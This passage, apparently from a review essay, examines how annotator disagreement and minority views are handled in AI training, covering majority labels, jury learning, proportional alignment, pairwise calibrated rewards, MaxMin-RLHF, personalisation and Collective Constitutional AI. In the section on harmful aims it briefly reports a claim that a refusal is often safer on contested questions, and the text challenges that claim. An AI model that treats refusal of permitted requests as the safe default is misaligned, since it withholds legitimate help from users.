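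*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority labels can also contradict each other. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators consider a certain phrase hateful. A panel of three will then call it hateful about 35 per cent of the time, so some posts with the phrase will be labelled hateful and others will not. The labels look random even though each annotator was consistent. A classifier that sees only the phrase and picks the likelier label will always call it not hateful.

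Dissenting labels can reflect annotators' experience rather than mistakes. Davani and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists disagreed systematically with ordinary crowd workers about hate speech. In another study, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. People with this kind of experience are rare on general crowd-work platforms, so they would usually lose a majority vote there.

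### Predicting each annotator's label

Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority label. Their main dataset had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 annotators had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with at least three labelling each post. The model shared most of its layers across annotators but had a separate output layer for each. To classify a new post, it predicted all 18 labels and took the majority.

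This worked slightly better than training on majority labels directly. The F1 score, which penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms, rose from 57.3 to 59.5 out of 100. On a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, the new method scored higher for two emotions and lower for four, mostly by small margins. It also predicted more accurately which posts would divide annotators, so a platform could send those posts to a human moderator. But the final label was still a majority vote, so dissenting annotators had no more influence over it than before.

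*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose who votes. It uses 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Among the 17,280 annotators, pairs who rated the same comment disagreed 36 per cent of the time about whether it was toxic at all. The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example by race, gender and political affiliation. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts how each juror would rate the comment, and returns the median verdict.

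The next table shows how far, on average, predictions were from annotators' ratings for a standard classifier and for the model of individual annotators. The groups overlap.

| Group | Annotators in the test data | Error of the standard classifier | Error of the individual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
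| Women | 6,985 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Men | 6,077 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The standard classifier was clearly worst at predicting Black annotators' ratings. But it did as well for Hispanic annotators as for White ones, even though there were over twenty times as many White annotators. A small group does badly under majority rule only if its members judge differently from everyone else. In the table, which uses US data, the classifier also predicted women's ratings better than men's. This counts against part of a claim in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective.

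Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14 per cent of comments. That figure probably overstates the effect of the moderators' choices, because the jury system also makes its predictions in a different way from the classifier. A jury with the same make-up as the original pool might also have differed from the classifier on some comments.

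Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same ratings to build a system that predicts which group a comment targets and how members of that group would rate it. Information about the annotators reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 22 per cent, and the error in predicting how much annotators would disagree by 33 per cent. The error in predicting the average rating among members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

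The system's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.88 when it used only the text, and still 0.88 when it also used the annotator's race. Adding her social media use and her opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem reduced the error to 0.79, as much as a full set of demographic details did. Fleisig and colleagues warn against assuming that all members of a group think alike.

They give two reasons to listen to the targeted group: its members are the most affected, and they probably know most about the harm. The first reason is about fairness and holds even if there is no correct label. The second is about accuracy and could justify giving some annotators more weight even if nobody had a right to a say. The experiment doesn't directly support either reason, because it tests how well a system can predict people's ratings, not whose ratings are right.

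### Does training amplify the majority?

People disagree about language models' responses too. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the disagreement because it includes ratings that differed by only one point on a five-point scale. Women gave higher toxicity ratings than men on average, but there was also plenty of disagreement within each group. Agreement about toxicity was 0.38 within each group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

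Ali and colleagues also found that training models on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on majority verdicts. This is a reason to keep disagreement in the data, but there were about three times as many individual ratings as responses, and the extra data may explain part of the gain. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily reflect minority views better.

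*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), a study of hate speech, found less benefit from changing the training method. It used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, to compare training on majority labels, training on the proportions of votes, and predicting each annotator separately. The first two methods were right on about 80 per cent of posts where the annotators agreed and 58 per cent where they did not. Predicting annotators separately, as Davani and colleagues had done, lowered accuracy on the disputed posts to 55 per cent.

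These accuracy figures appear to treat the majority's label as correct, so a prediction that matches the dissenting annotator would count as wrong. An accuracy of 58 per cent therefore implies that 58 per cent of predictions on disputed posts match the majority, not the roughly 70 per cent that Muhumuza and colleagues report. Another 29 per cent match the dissenter, and the rest match no annotator. The model trained on majority labels thus matched the majority twice as often as the dissenter, the same ratio as their votes, which is not evidence of amplification. Overconfidence is a clearer problem. When this model wrongly classified a post that had divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was still 71 per cent.

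Amplification is at least possible in language models. In the earlier example, strong training turned a 51 to 49 split into a model that gives the majority's response 98 per cent of the time. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. Training that amplified majority views would produce this pattern, but so could developers' use of similar data and methods.

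Some training methods reduce the influence of annotators who disagree with the rest. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those it rates as unreliable. On a dataset with 227 annotators, it rated most of them as reliable and discounted a sizeable number of others. One model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges the responses, rose from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent. The test doesn't show whether the discounted annotators were careless or had unusual values.

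Outsiders can rarely investigate this for commercial models. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. There is good evidence that annotators disagree and that some classifiers predict certain groups' judgements badly, but much weaker evidence that preference training makes the same people lose repeatedly. Each of Ali's participants rated only five responses, which is too few to tell. The Gab annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, which would be enough, but Davani and colleagues combine all 18 annotators into a single score.

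### Four complaints

Someone whose view does not prevail could have any of four complaints:

- She lost this vote.
- She loses nearly every vote.
- She loses on the questions that concern her own group most.
- Nobody like her was among the annotators.

Annotators who lose one vote have little ground for complaint, because someone has to lose if the developer needs a single label. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that majority rule is often thought to give losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when they have other chances to be in the majority. A persistent minority, meaning a group that loses most of the votes that matter to it, does not have that reason.

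The American legal scholar Lani Guinier argued in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) that majority rule is fair when majorities shift, so that today's losers can expect to win at other times. One of her examples is a Chicago high school that chose its prom music by vote. The Black students were outvoted on the songs and held a separate prom. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a persistent minority has a complaint even if the majority means well, because its members have to live in a world arranged according to other people's ideas. For instance, most annotators might sincerely want to protect a religious group from abuse but never share its members' view of what is insulting.

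Whether a group becomes a persistent minority depends on its size and on how closely its votes match other people's. Suppose 100 annotators vote on many questions and ten of them belong to a group.

| How the other 90 vote | How the ten vote | How often the ten get their way |
|---|---|---|
| 51 always on one side, 39 on the other | always with the 39 | never |
| 45 on each side | together | always |
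| each at random | together | 85% |
| each at random | each at random | 54% for each member |

In the first row, the ten lose every vote by 51 to 49. In the second, they decide every vote, and in the third, they could change the result about two times in three by switching sides. So a developer who knows only that a group makes up 10 per cent of the annotators can't tell whether it is powerless or unusually influential. To find out, the developer would have to track who votes with whom across many questions.

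A model's users can also be outvoted again and again. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user whose tastes in formality, detail and communication style are all in the minority. If 30 per cent of users are in the minority on each of the three, and the three are statistically independent, only 2.7 per cent lose on all of them. If the same people are in the minority each time, 30 per cent lose on all three. The average user gets her way equally often in both cases.

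A group can win most votes and still lose the ones it cares about most. Suppose a religious minority agrees with the majority on 95 of every 100 comments, but the other five are about its own religion and it is outvoted on all of them. Its members have a serious complaint, even though they get their way 95 per cent of the time. The complaint is about more than how strongly they feel, because these comments are about them, while other annotators might feel just as strongly about comments that don't affect them.

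In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill warned of a "tyranny of the majority" that can operate through social pressure as well as law. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he accepted that a minority must expect to be outvoted in parliament but argued that it should still have representatives there in proportion to its numbers. A minority that loses after a debate has at least had the chance to persuade people. Annotators don't usually debate, and a majority label doesn't record the losing side's arguments or votes. Unless the developer keeps the individual labels, a minority of annotators therefore gains less from being in the pool than a minority of citizens gains from having seats in parliament.

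Some developers exclude dissenters on purpose. Coyne reports that OpenAI's researchers used 75 per cent agreement with their own labels as a rough cut-off when they recruited annotators for InstructGPT. He considers this reasonable if annotators are only meant to apply the designers' judgement to more cases. The cut-off makes no sense if the company wants to learn what the public thinks, or claims that the public has approved the result. In that case, he argues, the company may appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control.

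### Rights fixed before the vote

A developer can decide some questions in advance instead of leaving them to a majority of annotators, for example by ruling that threats against a group are never acceptable. In a DeepMind project that Coyne describes, annotators judged whether a response broke specific rules, including one against threatening statements, but they could not vote to abolish that rule.

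Rights mainly help people who lose on matters that concern their own group, and they limit how badly a persistent minority can fare. But annotators still have to decide what counts as a threat, and the targeted group can be outvoted on that too. If rights also settled milder disputes, such as whether a joke is offensive, there would be very little left to vote on. Rights help people who are absent from the annotator pool only if whoever writes the rules already understands their concerns.

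### Votes for those affected

The most direct response to the complaint that outsiders decide what counts as an insult to a group is to let the group decide. Gordon and colleagues let the make-up of a jury depend on the comment. For example, a news site might reserve four of the twelve seats for members of the group that an article is about. Those four could still be outvoted eight to four. A jury drawn entirely from the group would leave the decision to the group.

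It is often hard to say who is affected. In a small test, the system that Fleisig and colleagues built identified the targeted groups exactly in only 58 per cent of comments. They also note that comments accusing one group of harming another are difficult, where both groups could claim the deciding vote. On assisted dying, terminally ill people, disabled people and doctors could all say that the question concerns them most. Even when everyone agrees on which group is affected, the majority of that group may overrule its minority.

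Muhumuza and colleagues point out that members of a targeted group who are given the votes would have to read a great deal of abuse about themselves, which is psychologically taxing. They recommend voluntary participation, fair pay and mental-health support. A system that predicts members' ratings would spare them some of this work, but Fleisig and colleagues say it is no substitute for adequate representation in the data.

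### A corrected sample

When someone was absent from the annotator pool, the natural remedy is to include people like her. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers borrow methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or let the people a model affects elect representatives to give feedback. If a company can't recruit enough members of a group, it can give extra weight to those it has, though it then relies heavily on a few people's opinions.

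A diverse pool can still include few people from each minority group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a preference dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. That is an average of 20 per country, so a group that makes up 10 per cent of each country would have about two members per national sample.

Sampling annotators in proportion to the population doesn't help a persistent minority. If a group is 10 per cent of the population but only 2 per cent of the annotators, correcting the sample gives it five times as many votes, but it may still lose every time. Coyne mentions the view that small groups should have some influence even when their numbers don't entitle them to it. A developer who accepts this view would have to depart from equal votes, rather than just correct the sample, by giving small groups more than their proportional share.

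### Other rules also produce losers

Defenders of majority rule can reply that any rule disappoints someone. Suppose a platform treats a comment as toxic whenever at least one of five annotators objects. This protects small groups much better, but if each annotator independently objects to 5 per cent of harmless comments, the platform will flag about 23 per cent of them. Some of those comments may come from the groups the rule is meant to protect. Davani and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers overestimated the toxicity of African American English.

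This is a good reply to someone who lost once, but a poor one to someone who always loses, because rules can differ in how they spread losses even if they all produce some. In the first row of the table of 100 annotators, the ten never get their way under majority rule. Under lottery voting, their side would win 49 per cent of the time. But identical insults would then get different labels depending on the draw, which a moderation team would find hard to justify to the people who wrote them or to their targets.

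## Training objectives that give minorities a share

A moderation team needs one label for each comment, but a language model answers the same question many times and can vary its answer. Several researchers have used this to design training objectives that protect outvoted groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging everyone's preferences into one reward puts minority groups at a disadvantage before anyone deploys the model, and that later fixes leave this cause in place. A developer could instead give each group a share of the responses, train several reward models, or train for the group that fares worst. Any of these can stop a majority's favourite from winning outright.

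### Shares in proportion to first choices

On the assisted-dying prompt, a proportional policy gives A, the direct answer, 51 per cent of the time and B, the balanced one, 49 per cent. This amounts to lottery voting with a new draw in every conversation. A developer who knew each annotator's first choice could train towards these shares directly, but pairwise comparisons don't always reveal first choices. Consider two populations that rank responses X, Y and Z:

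- Population 1: a third rank X, Y, Z, a third rank Y, X, Z, and a third rank Z, X, Y.
- Population 2: two-thirds rank X, Y, Z, and a third rank Z, Y, X.

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds X to Z, and two-thirds Y to Z. But Y is the first choice of a third of the people in population 1 and of nobody in population 2.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so that share can't exceed the response's vote share in its worst contest. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to this limit, u.

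In the assisted-dying example, the limits are 51 per cent for A, 49 per cent for B, and zero for C, the refusal, because everyone prefers B to C. The limits add up to 100 per cent, so the policy is exactly proportional. For X, Y and Z, the limits are two-thirds, one-third and one-third, which the method scales down to 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The people in population 1 who rank Y or Z first therefore get three-quarters of a proportional share. In population 2, Y appears 25 per cent of the time although nobody ranks it first.

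Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four requirements:

- *Monotonicity*: if some annotators move a response up their rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets at least as much probability.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each response's probability is at least α times the share of annotators who rank it first, for some positive α.
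- *Population-bounded manipulability*: if a group with a share w of the population misreports its preferences, its favourite's probability can't exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1.

Both constants are ½ for this method, so a group of 20 per cent cannot raise its favourite's probability above 60 per cent by lying. Borda's rule satisfies monotonicity and Pareto efficiency but neither of the new requirements, and maximal lotteries satisfy only Pareto efficiency. Lottery voting satisfies all four, but a developer can't run it on pairwise data.

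Proportional alignment is weaker than its name suggests, because α can vary with the population and can be very small. Kim and colleagues show that with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee an α above 2/M. Their own method guarantees 2/M, so with ten responses, every group gets at least a fifth of its proportional share. It can do this because any two responses split the votes between them, so their limits add up to at most 1 and all M limits add up to at most M/2.

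The guarantee shrinks as the list of responses grows, which makes the method vulnerable to near-copies. Suppose the developer samples five wordings of the direct answer, and annotators split evenly between any two of them. Each wording then has a limit of 50 per cent, while the balanced answer, B, still has a limit of 49. B falls from 49 per cent of responses to 16, even though no annotator has changed her mind about whether the model should answer directly. A developer who wants proportional shares would first have to decide which responses count as the same answer.

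### Between proportionality and the Condorcet winner

No policy can always be proportional and always give the Condorcet winner. Suppose there are only two responses, and 51 per cent prefer A while 49 per cent prefer B. Condorcet consistency requires the policy to give A every time, but proportional alignment requires it to give B at least occasionally. The same conflict arises whenever anyone ranks something other than the Condorcet winner first, however small α is.

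The proof depends on requiring the winner to get all the probability. A developer could instead require only that the winner be the most common response. Kim and colleagues' method always meets this weaker requirement, because a Condorcet winner's limit is above one half and every other response's is below. Exact proportionality doesn't guarantee even this. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank X, Y, Z, 40 per cent rank Z, Y, X, and 20 per cent rank Y first. Y beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but lottery voting gives Y only 20 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues' method gives Y 43 per cent of the time and the others 29 per cent each.

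To move the policy closer to the Condorcet winner, Kim and colleagues multiply each response's limit by e^(βu) before scaling the results to sum to 1. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets how strongly RLHF favours high rewards.) At β = 0, the policy is the proportional one. As β goes to infinity, the policy approaches always choosing the response whose worst contest result is better than any other response's worst result, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. The table shows how often the policy gives A when C gets nothing.

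| β | A leads B by 51 to 49 | A leads B by 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 60% |
| 10 | 56% | 92% |
| 100 | 88% | 100% |

With a moderate β, the fraction of its share that a minority keeps therefore depends heavily on its size. At β = 10, a minority of 49 per cent keeps most of its share and one of 40 per cent keeps a fifth, while one of 10 per cent would see its preferred response about once in 27,000 conversations. Small groups, which majority rule is most likely to outvote every time, lose the most from this compromise.

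Every finite β also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), since it can make a response less likely than one below it in the majority's ranking. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example equivalent to ten annotators:

- three rank X, Y, Z
- one ranks Y, Z, X
- three rank Z, X, Y
- three rank Z, Y, X

The majority's ranking is Z, X, Y. But X's worst result is 30 per cent, against Z, while Y gets 40 per cent against both rivals. Y is therefore more likely than X at any finite β, although 60 per cent prefer X to Y. At β = 0, the policy gives Z 46 per cent of the time, Y 31 per cent and X 23 per cent. Proportionality doesn't justify putting Y above X either, since three annotators rank X first and only one ranks Y first. The method makes this error because it has no information about first choices.

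### The proportional method in practice

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 comparisons at a time. They measured how often people would prefer the policy's choice to a random film (the win rate) and what fraction of its proportional share the worst-served group received. Standard RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) had win rates of 78 and 77 per cent, but both gave the worst-served group none of its share. The proportional policy had a win rate of 60 per cent and gave that group 49 per cent of its share. The win rate favours RLHF by construction, because the chance of beating a random film is essentially a Borda score.

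A single group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. The new method reduced this to 0.09 points at β = 1. However, the limits were loose, averaging 19 per cent per film, although the true shares of 20 films must average 5 per cent.

The results for language models are weaker. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on ten questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. At β = 0, the worst-served group got 9 per cent of its proportional share, less than half of what the exact formula guarantees for ten responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of RLHF without a separate reward model, gave that group almost nothing. But people preferred DPO's answers to the original model's 86 per cent of the time, compared with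 62 per cent for the proportional policy.

In another test, on 52,000 general prompts, GPT-4.1 simulated a population split 80 to 20 over the style of the responses or their level of expertise. For style, the worst-served group got 50 per cent of its share, compared with 38 per cent under DPO. For expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. The formula gives exact shares when there are only two kinds of response, so 100 per cent was possible in theory. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the unclear result to noise, because GPT-4.1 also classified the responses. They present the experiments as initial evidence.

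### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and weight them to preserve the disagreement among annotators. Pairwise calibration requires that, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the assisted-dying example, a reward model that ranks A, B, C with weight 0.51 and one that ranks B, C, A with weight 0.49 meet this requirement exactly. If the developer trains a separate policy on each and the system picks one at random for each conversation, according to the weights, it gives A 51 per cent of the time.

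This method doesn't require knowing who the annotators are or which groups they belong to. But calibration on pairs doesn't ensure proportional shares. The three rankings of X, Y and Z in population 1 form a perfectly calibrated set for either population, and so do the two rankings in population 2. Y would appear a third of the time with one set and never with the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't resolve this ambiguity, and suggest asking annotators for rankings or for the best of several responses.

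A fairly small set of reward models is enough for approximate calibration. Suppose the developer draws n annotators at random and builds one reward model for each. If a share p of the population prefers one response, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). With 25 reward models, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01, a typical error of no more than ten percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but they also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with every share known. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, train each to correct the remaining errors, and then adjust the weights.

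They tried this with a small Llama model on four datasets, three of them with human annotators. Sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward that only picks the winner of each pair, and the gains tapered off after about six. Such a reward is a weak baseline because it is off by 49 percentage points on a 51 to 49 split, whereas a Bradley–Terry model predicts shares. In the assisted-dying example, the best single ranking has an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.03 for the Bradley–Terry fit. The experiments show that a few reward models can represent disagreement better than one fixed ranking, but not that they predict it better than the standard Bradley–Terry reward model.

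### Training for the group that fares worst

A proportional policy gives a small group only a small share. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an objective that ignores group size. They start with a reward model for each of several groups, assign each annotator to the group whose model best predicts her choices, refit the models, and repeat. They then train the policy to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

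This max-min rule gives different results on assisted dying depending on the utilities. The next table uses the two sets of utilities from the discussion of strong and slight preferences and leaves out the penalty.

| | Utilities of A, B for the 51% | Utilities of A, B for the 49% | Max-min policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority cares more | 1, 0.9 | 0, 1 | A 9%, B 91% |
| Majority cares more | 1, 0.05 | 0.9, 1 | A 90%, B 10% |

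Each policy gives both groups an average utility of about 0.91. C never appears, because both groups prefer B to it. The result would be the same if the minority were 1 per cent of the population.

Comparisons can't fully determine these utilities, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change any predicted choice. The max-min policy therefore depends on where each group's zero is set, as distortion does. If we add 1 to the minority's utilities in the top row, the max-min policy switches to giving A every time.

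Max-min ignores group size, so a tiny group can decide for everyone. Suppose that all 1,000 people in a population value the refusal at 0.4, while 999 value the balanced answer at 1 and one person values it at 0. The max-min policy always refuses because that is best for the one person, and average utility falls from 0.999 to 0.4. A less extreme rule could give the worst-off group extra weight without ignoring everyone else. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the end point, p = −∞, of a family of aggregation rules that allows such compromises.

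Chakraborty and colleagues first showed experimentally that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. When the two groups were equal in size, the model predicted about 70 per cent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, it predicted only 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. They then trained Tulu2-7B, a mid-sized language model. In one test, the max-min version beat the original model 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. A version trained with a single reward from a ten-to-one split beat the original 55 and 45 per cent of the time, respectively.

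However, the max-min model's data appear to have come equally from both groups, so that balance may explain part of the difference. A single reward trained on balanced data scored 56 and 52 per cent. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results on only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested max-min training when the minority supplies little data, and found that the minority came close to parity only when its share reached about 20 per cent. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a group that supplies 1 per cent of 10,000 comparisons has just 100. The policy may then be optimised for a poor estimate of what the group wants, which makes the problem of tiny groups worse.

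Their remedy is a reward model with a shared part, which learns what people have in common, and only a few weights learned separately for each group. They tested it on school mathematics problems, with a simulated minority that liked long, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.415.

| Minority's share of the data | Max-min | With a shared layer |
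|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helps when the minority is small but does worse than the original method when the minority's share is 15 or 20 per cent. In a test on film reviews, it did better at every share from 1 to 20 per cent. Sharing seems to help most when a group has too little data to learn from alone, and can make the group less distinct when it has enough.

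### Harmful aims and single answers

A rule that gives every group a share also gives one to people who want the model to help them threaten someone. This includes proportional alignment, which must give some probability to any response that some annotators rank first. The developer would therefore have to exclude dangerous responses beforehand, as under lottery voting, and people may disagree about which responses are dangerous.

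Halpern and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. They measure how often a reward model disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair, and call the model an outlier if its disagreement rate is far higher than that of the best single reward model. They prove that outliers can have only limited weight in a well-calibrated set, and that a developer can remove them without worsening calibration by more than a limited amount.

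The guarantee is of little use when people disagree a lot. In one of the paper's datasets, an average of 63 per cent of annotators chose the majority's option. A reward that always sided with the majority would therefore disagree with annotators 37 per cent of the time, and one that always sided with the minority would disagree 63 per cent. The theorem covers only rewards that disagree at least twice as often as the best one, so nothing in that dataset could count as an outlier. More importantly, the test detects unusual views, not harmful ones. It could remove a small religious group with distinctive tastes and keep people who agree with everyone else on most prompts but want help with harassment on a few.

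Proportional policies are also fair only over many conversations. A user who wants the balanced answer and asks about assisted dying once has a 51 per cent chance of getting the direct one. As with lottery voting, slightly fewer people get their preferred response than if the model always gave A, but the policy partly protects the developer against misjudging how much people care. With the utilities in the max-min table, it yields an average welfare of about 0.73 if the minority cares more and 0.74 if the majority does. Always giving A yields 0.51 and 0.95 respectively.

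Halpern and colleagues suggest that the system could instead show several viewpoints or merge them into one answer. On assisted dying, showing several viewpoints is very close to B, which is what the 49 per cent wanted. They also say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions, which here means B or C. That may be good policy, but giving B or C sides with one group of annotators, just as giving A does.

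### A different model for each user

If each user's preference were known, the model could give A to the 51 per cent of users who prefer it and B to the rest, and nobody would be outvoted. The reward models of Halpern and colleagues allow a simple version of this, in which the user declares a preference and the system picks the policy that best fits it. Imperfect guesses about users' preferences also help. If the system guesses correctly for 80 per cent of users, 80 per cent get the response they prefer, compared with 51 per cent if it always gives A.

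The developer still has to choose a default for new users who have declared no preference, and those users may split 51 to 49 per cent over which default they want. Some questions also have correct answers that don't depend on the user's preferences, such as whether assisted dying is legal where she lives. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and increase polarisation, which is one reason they prefer a small set of policies to one for each user.

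A harder problem is that people care about what the model tells others. The 49 per cent object to the model taking sides on assisted dying. Giving them B solves the problem if they only dislike being lectured, but not if they think that a widely used model shouldn't steer anyone towards a decision about ending their life, because half the population still gets the direct answer. A developer might reasonably ignore a wish to control what other adults read, but the objection is harder to ignore if some of those who get the direct answer are ill and easily influenced.

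Personalisation fails when the response affects someone outside the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a post that mocks a religious minority. A model that follows the user's preferences will write it, and members of that minority have no say. Under majority rule, they would at least have had votes if the developer had recruited them as annotators. A personal filter could hide the post from them, but not from their neighbours. A persistent minority can therefore do worse under personalisation than under majority rule.

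Personalisation can therefore settle disagreements about tone, length and perhaps directness, which mainly affect the user. Limits that protect other people have to apply to every user's model, even if the user rejects them, so people who disagree about the limits still need a way to reach one decision.

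## Written principles for a model, chosen with public input

Two companies have asked members of the public to help write the limits that apply to every user's model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let about a thousand Americans vote on principles and trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked a similar number of people around the world to rank responses, then used their rankings to revise its rules.

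### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They required some familiarity with generative AI because trials without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as one that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant. One statement they considered irrelevant was a demand that the AI report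 illegal activity, which a constitution can't make a model do.

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus and kept the highest. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution has 75 principles containing 95 distinct ideas. They chose the cut-off to match the number of ideas in the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models, because they expected training to work better with a similar text. They didn't base it on a view about how much agreement a principle needs.

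### Group-aware consensus

The measure starts by sorting participants into clusters of people who vote alike. For a statement s, it then multiplies the shares of each cluster that agree:

GAC(s) = P(agree | cluster 1, s) × P(agree | cluster 2, s) × …

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any cluster has no one who agrees. In the next example, 100 people in two clusters vote on how a model should handle questions like the one about assisted dying.

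| Statement | Agree in cluster 1 (60 people) | Agree in cluster 2 (40 people) | Agree overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take a position when asked" | 57 | 3 | 60% | 0.95 × 0.075 = 0.07 |
| "Set out both sides" | 33 | 22 | 55% | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 |

The second statement ranks higher although fewer people agree with it, because its support comes from both clusters. The size of the clusters does not affect the scores. If the second cluster had 4 people instead of 40, its opposition would lower the first statement's score just as much.

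*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The objection is correct, but the majorities were large. The lowest score among the adopted statements was 0.723, so at least 72.3 per cent of each cluster agreed with each one. Huang and colleagues found two clusters, with 708 and 386 people (1,094 in total, which is more than the number of participants they report). At those sizes, a score of 0.723 requires about 82 per cent agreement overall.

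The measure protects a minority only if the clustering places it in its own cluster. Suppose a religious group makes up 10 per cent of each of the two clusters and rejects a statement everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and enters the constitution. A minority of that size could reject every principle without lowering any score below the cut-off.

Chance also affected which statements were included. On average, each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes, roughly 50 of them from the smaller cluster. If 85 per cent of each cluster agree with a statement, its true score is 0.72, but a sample of that size could easily give a score anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.83. The median score was 0.70, so many statements must have been close to the cut-off.

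### How the trained model compared

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question contains too little information to answer it.

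Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but judged Anthropic's version slightly more harmless. The gap of 22 Elo points means that it would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. (The table of results labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

The public model's answers to survey questions were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial model, and people can want a model that doesn't share their politics, so this result is not necessarily a failure.

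None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The lower bias may come from the principles on equality and disability, but the experiment can't show which principles caused it.

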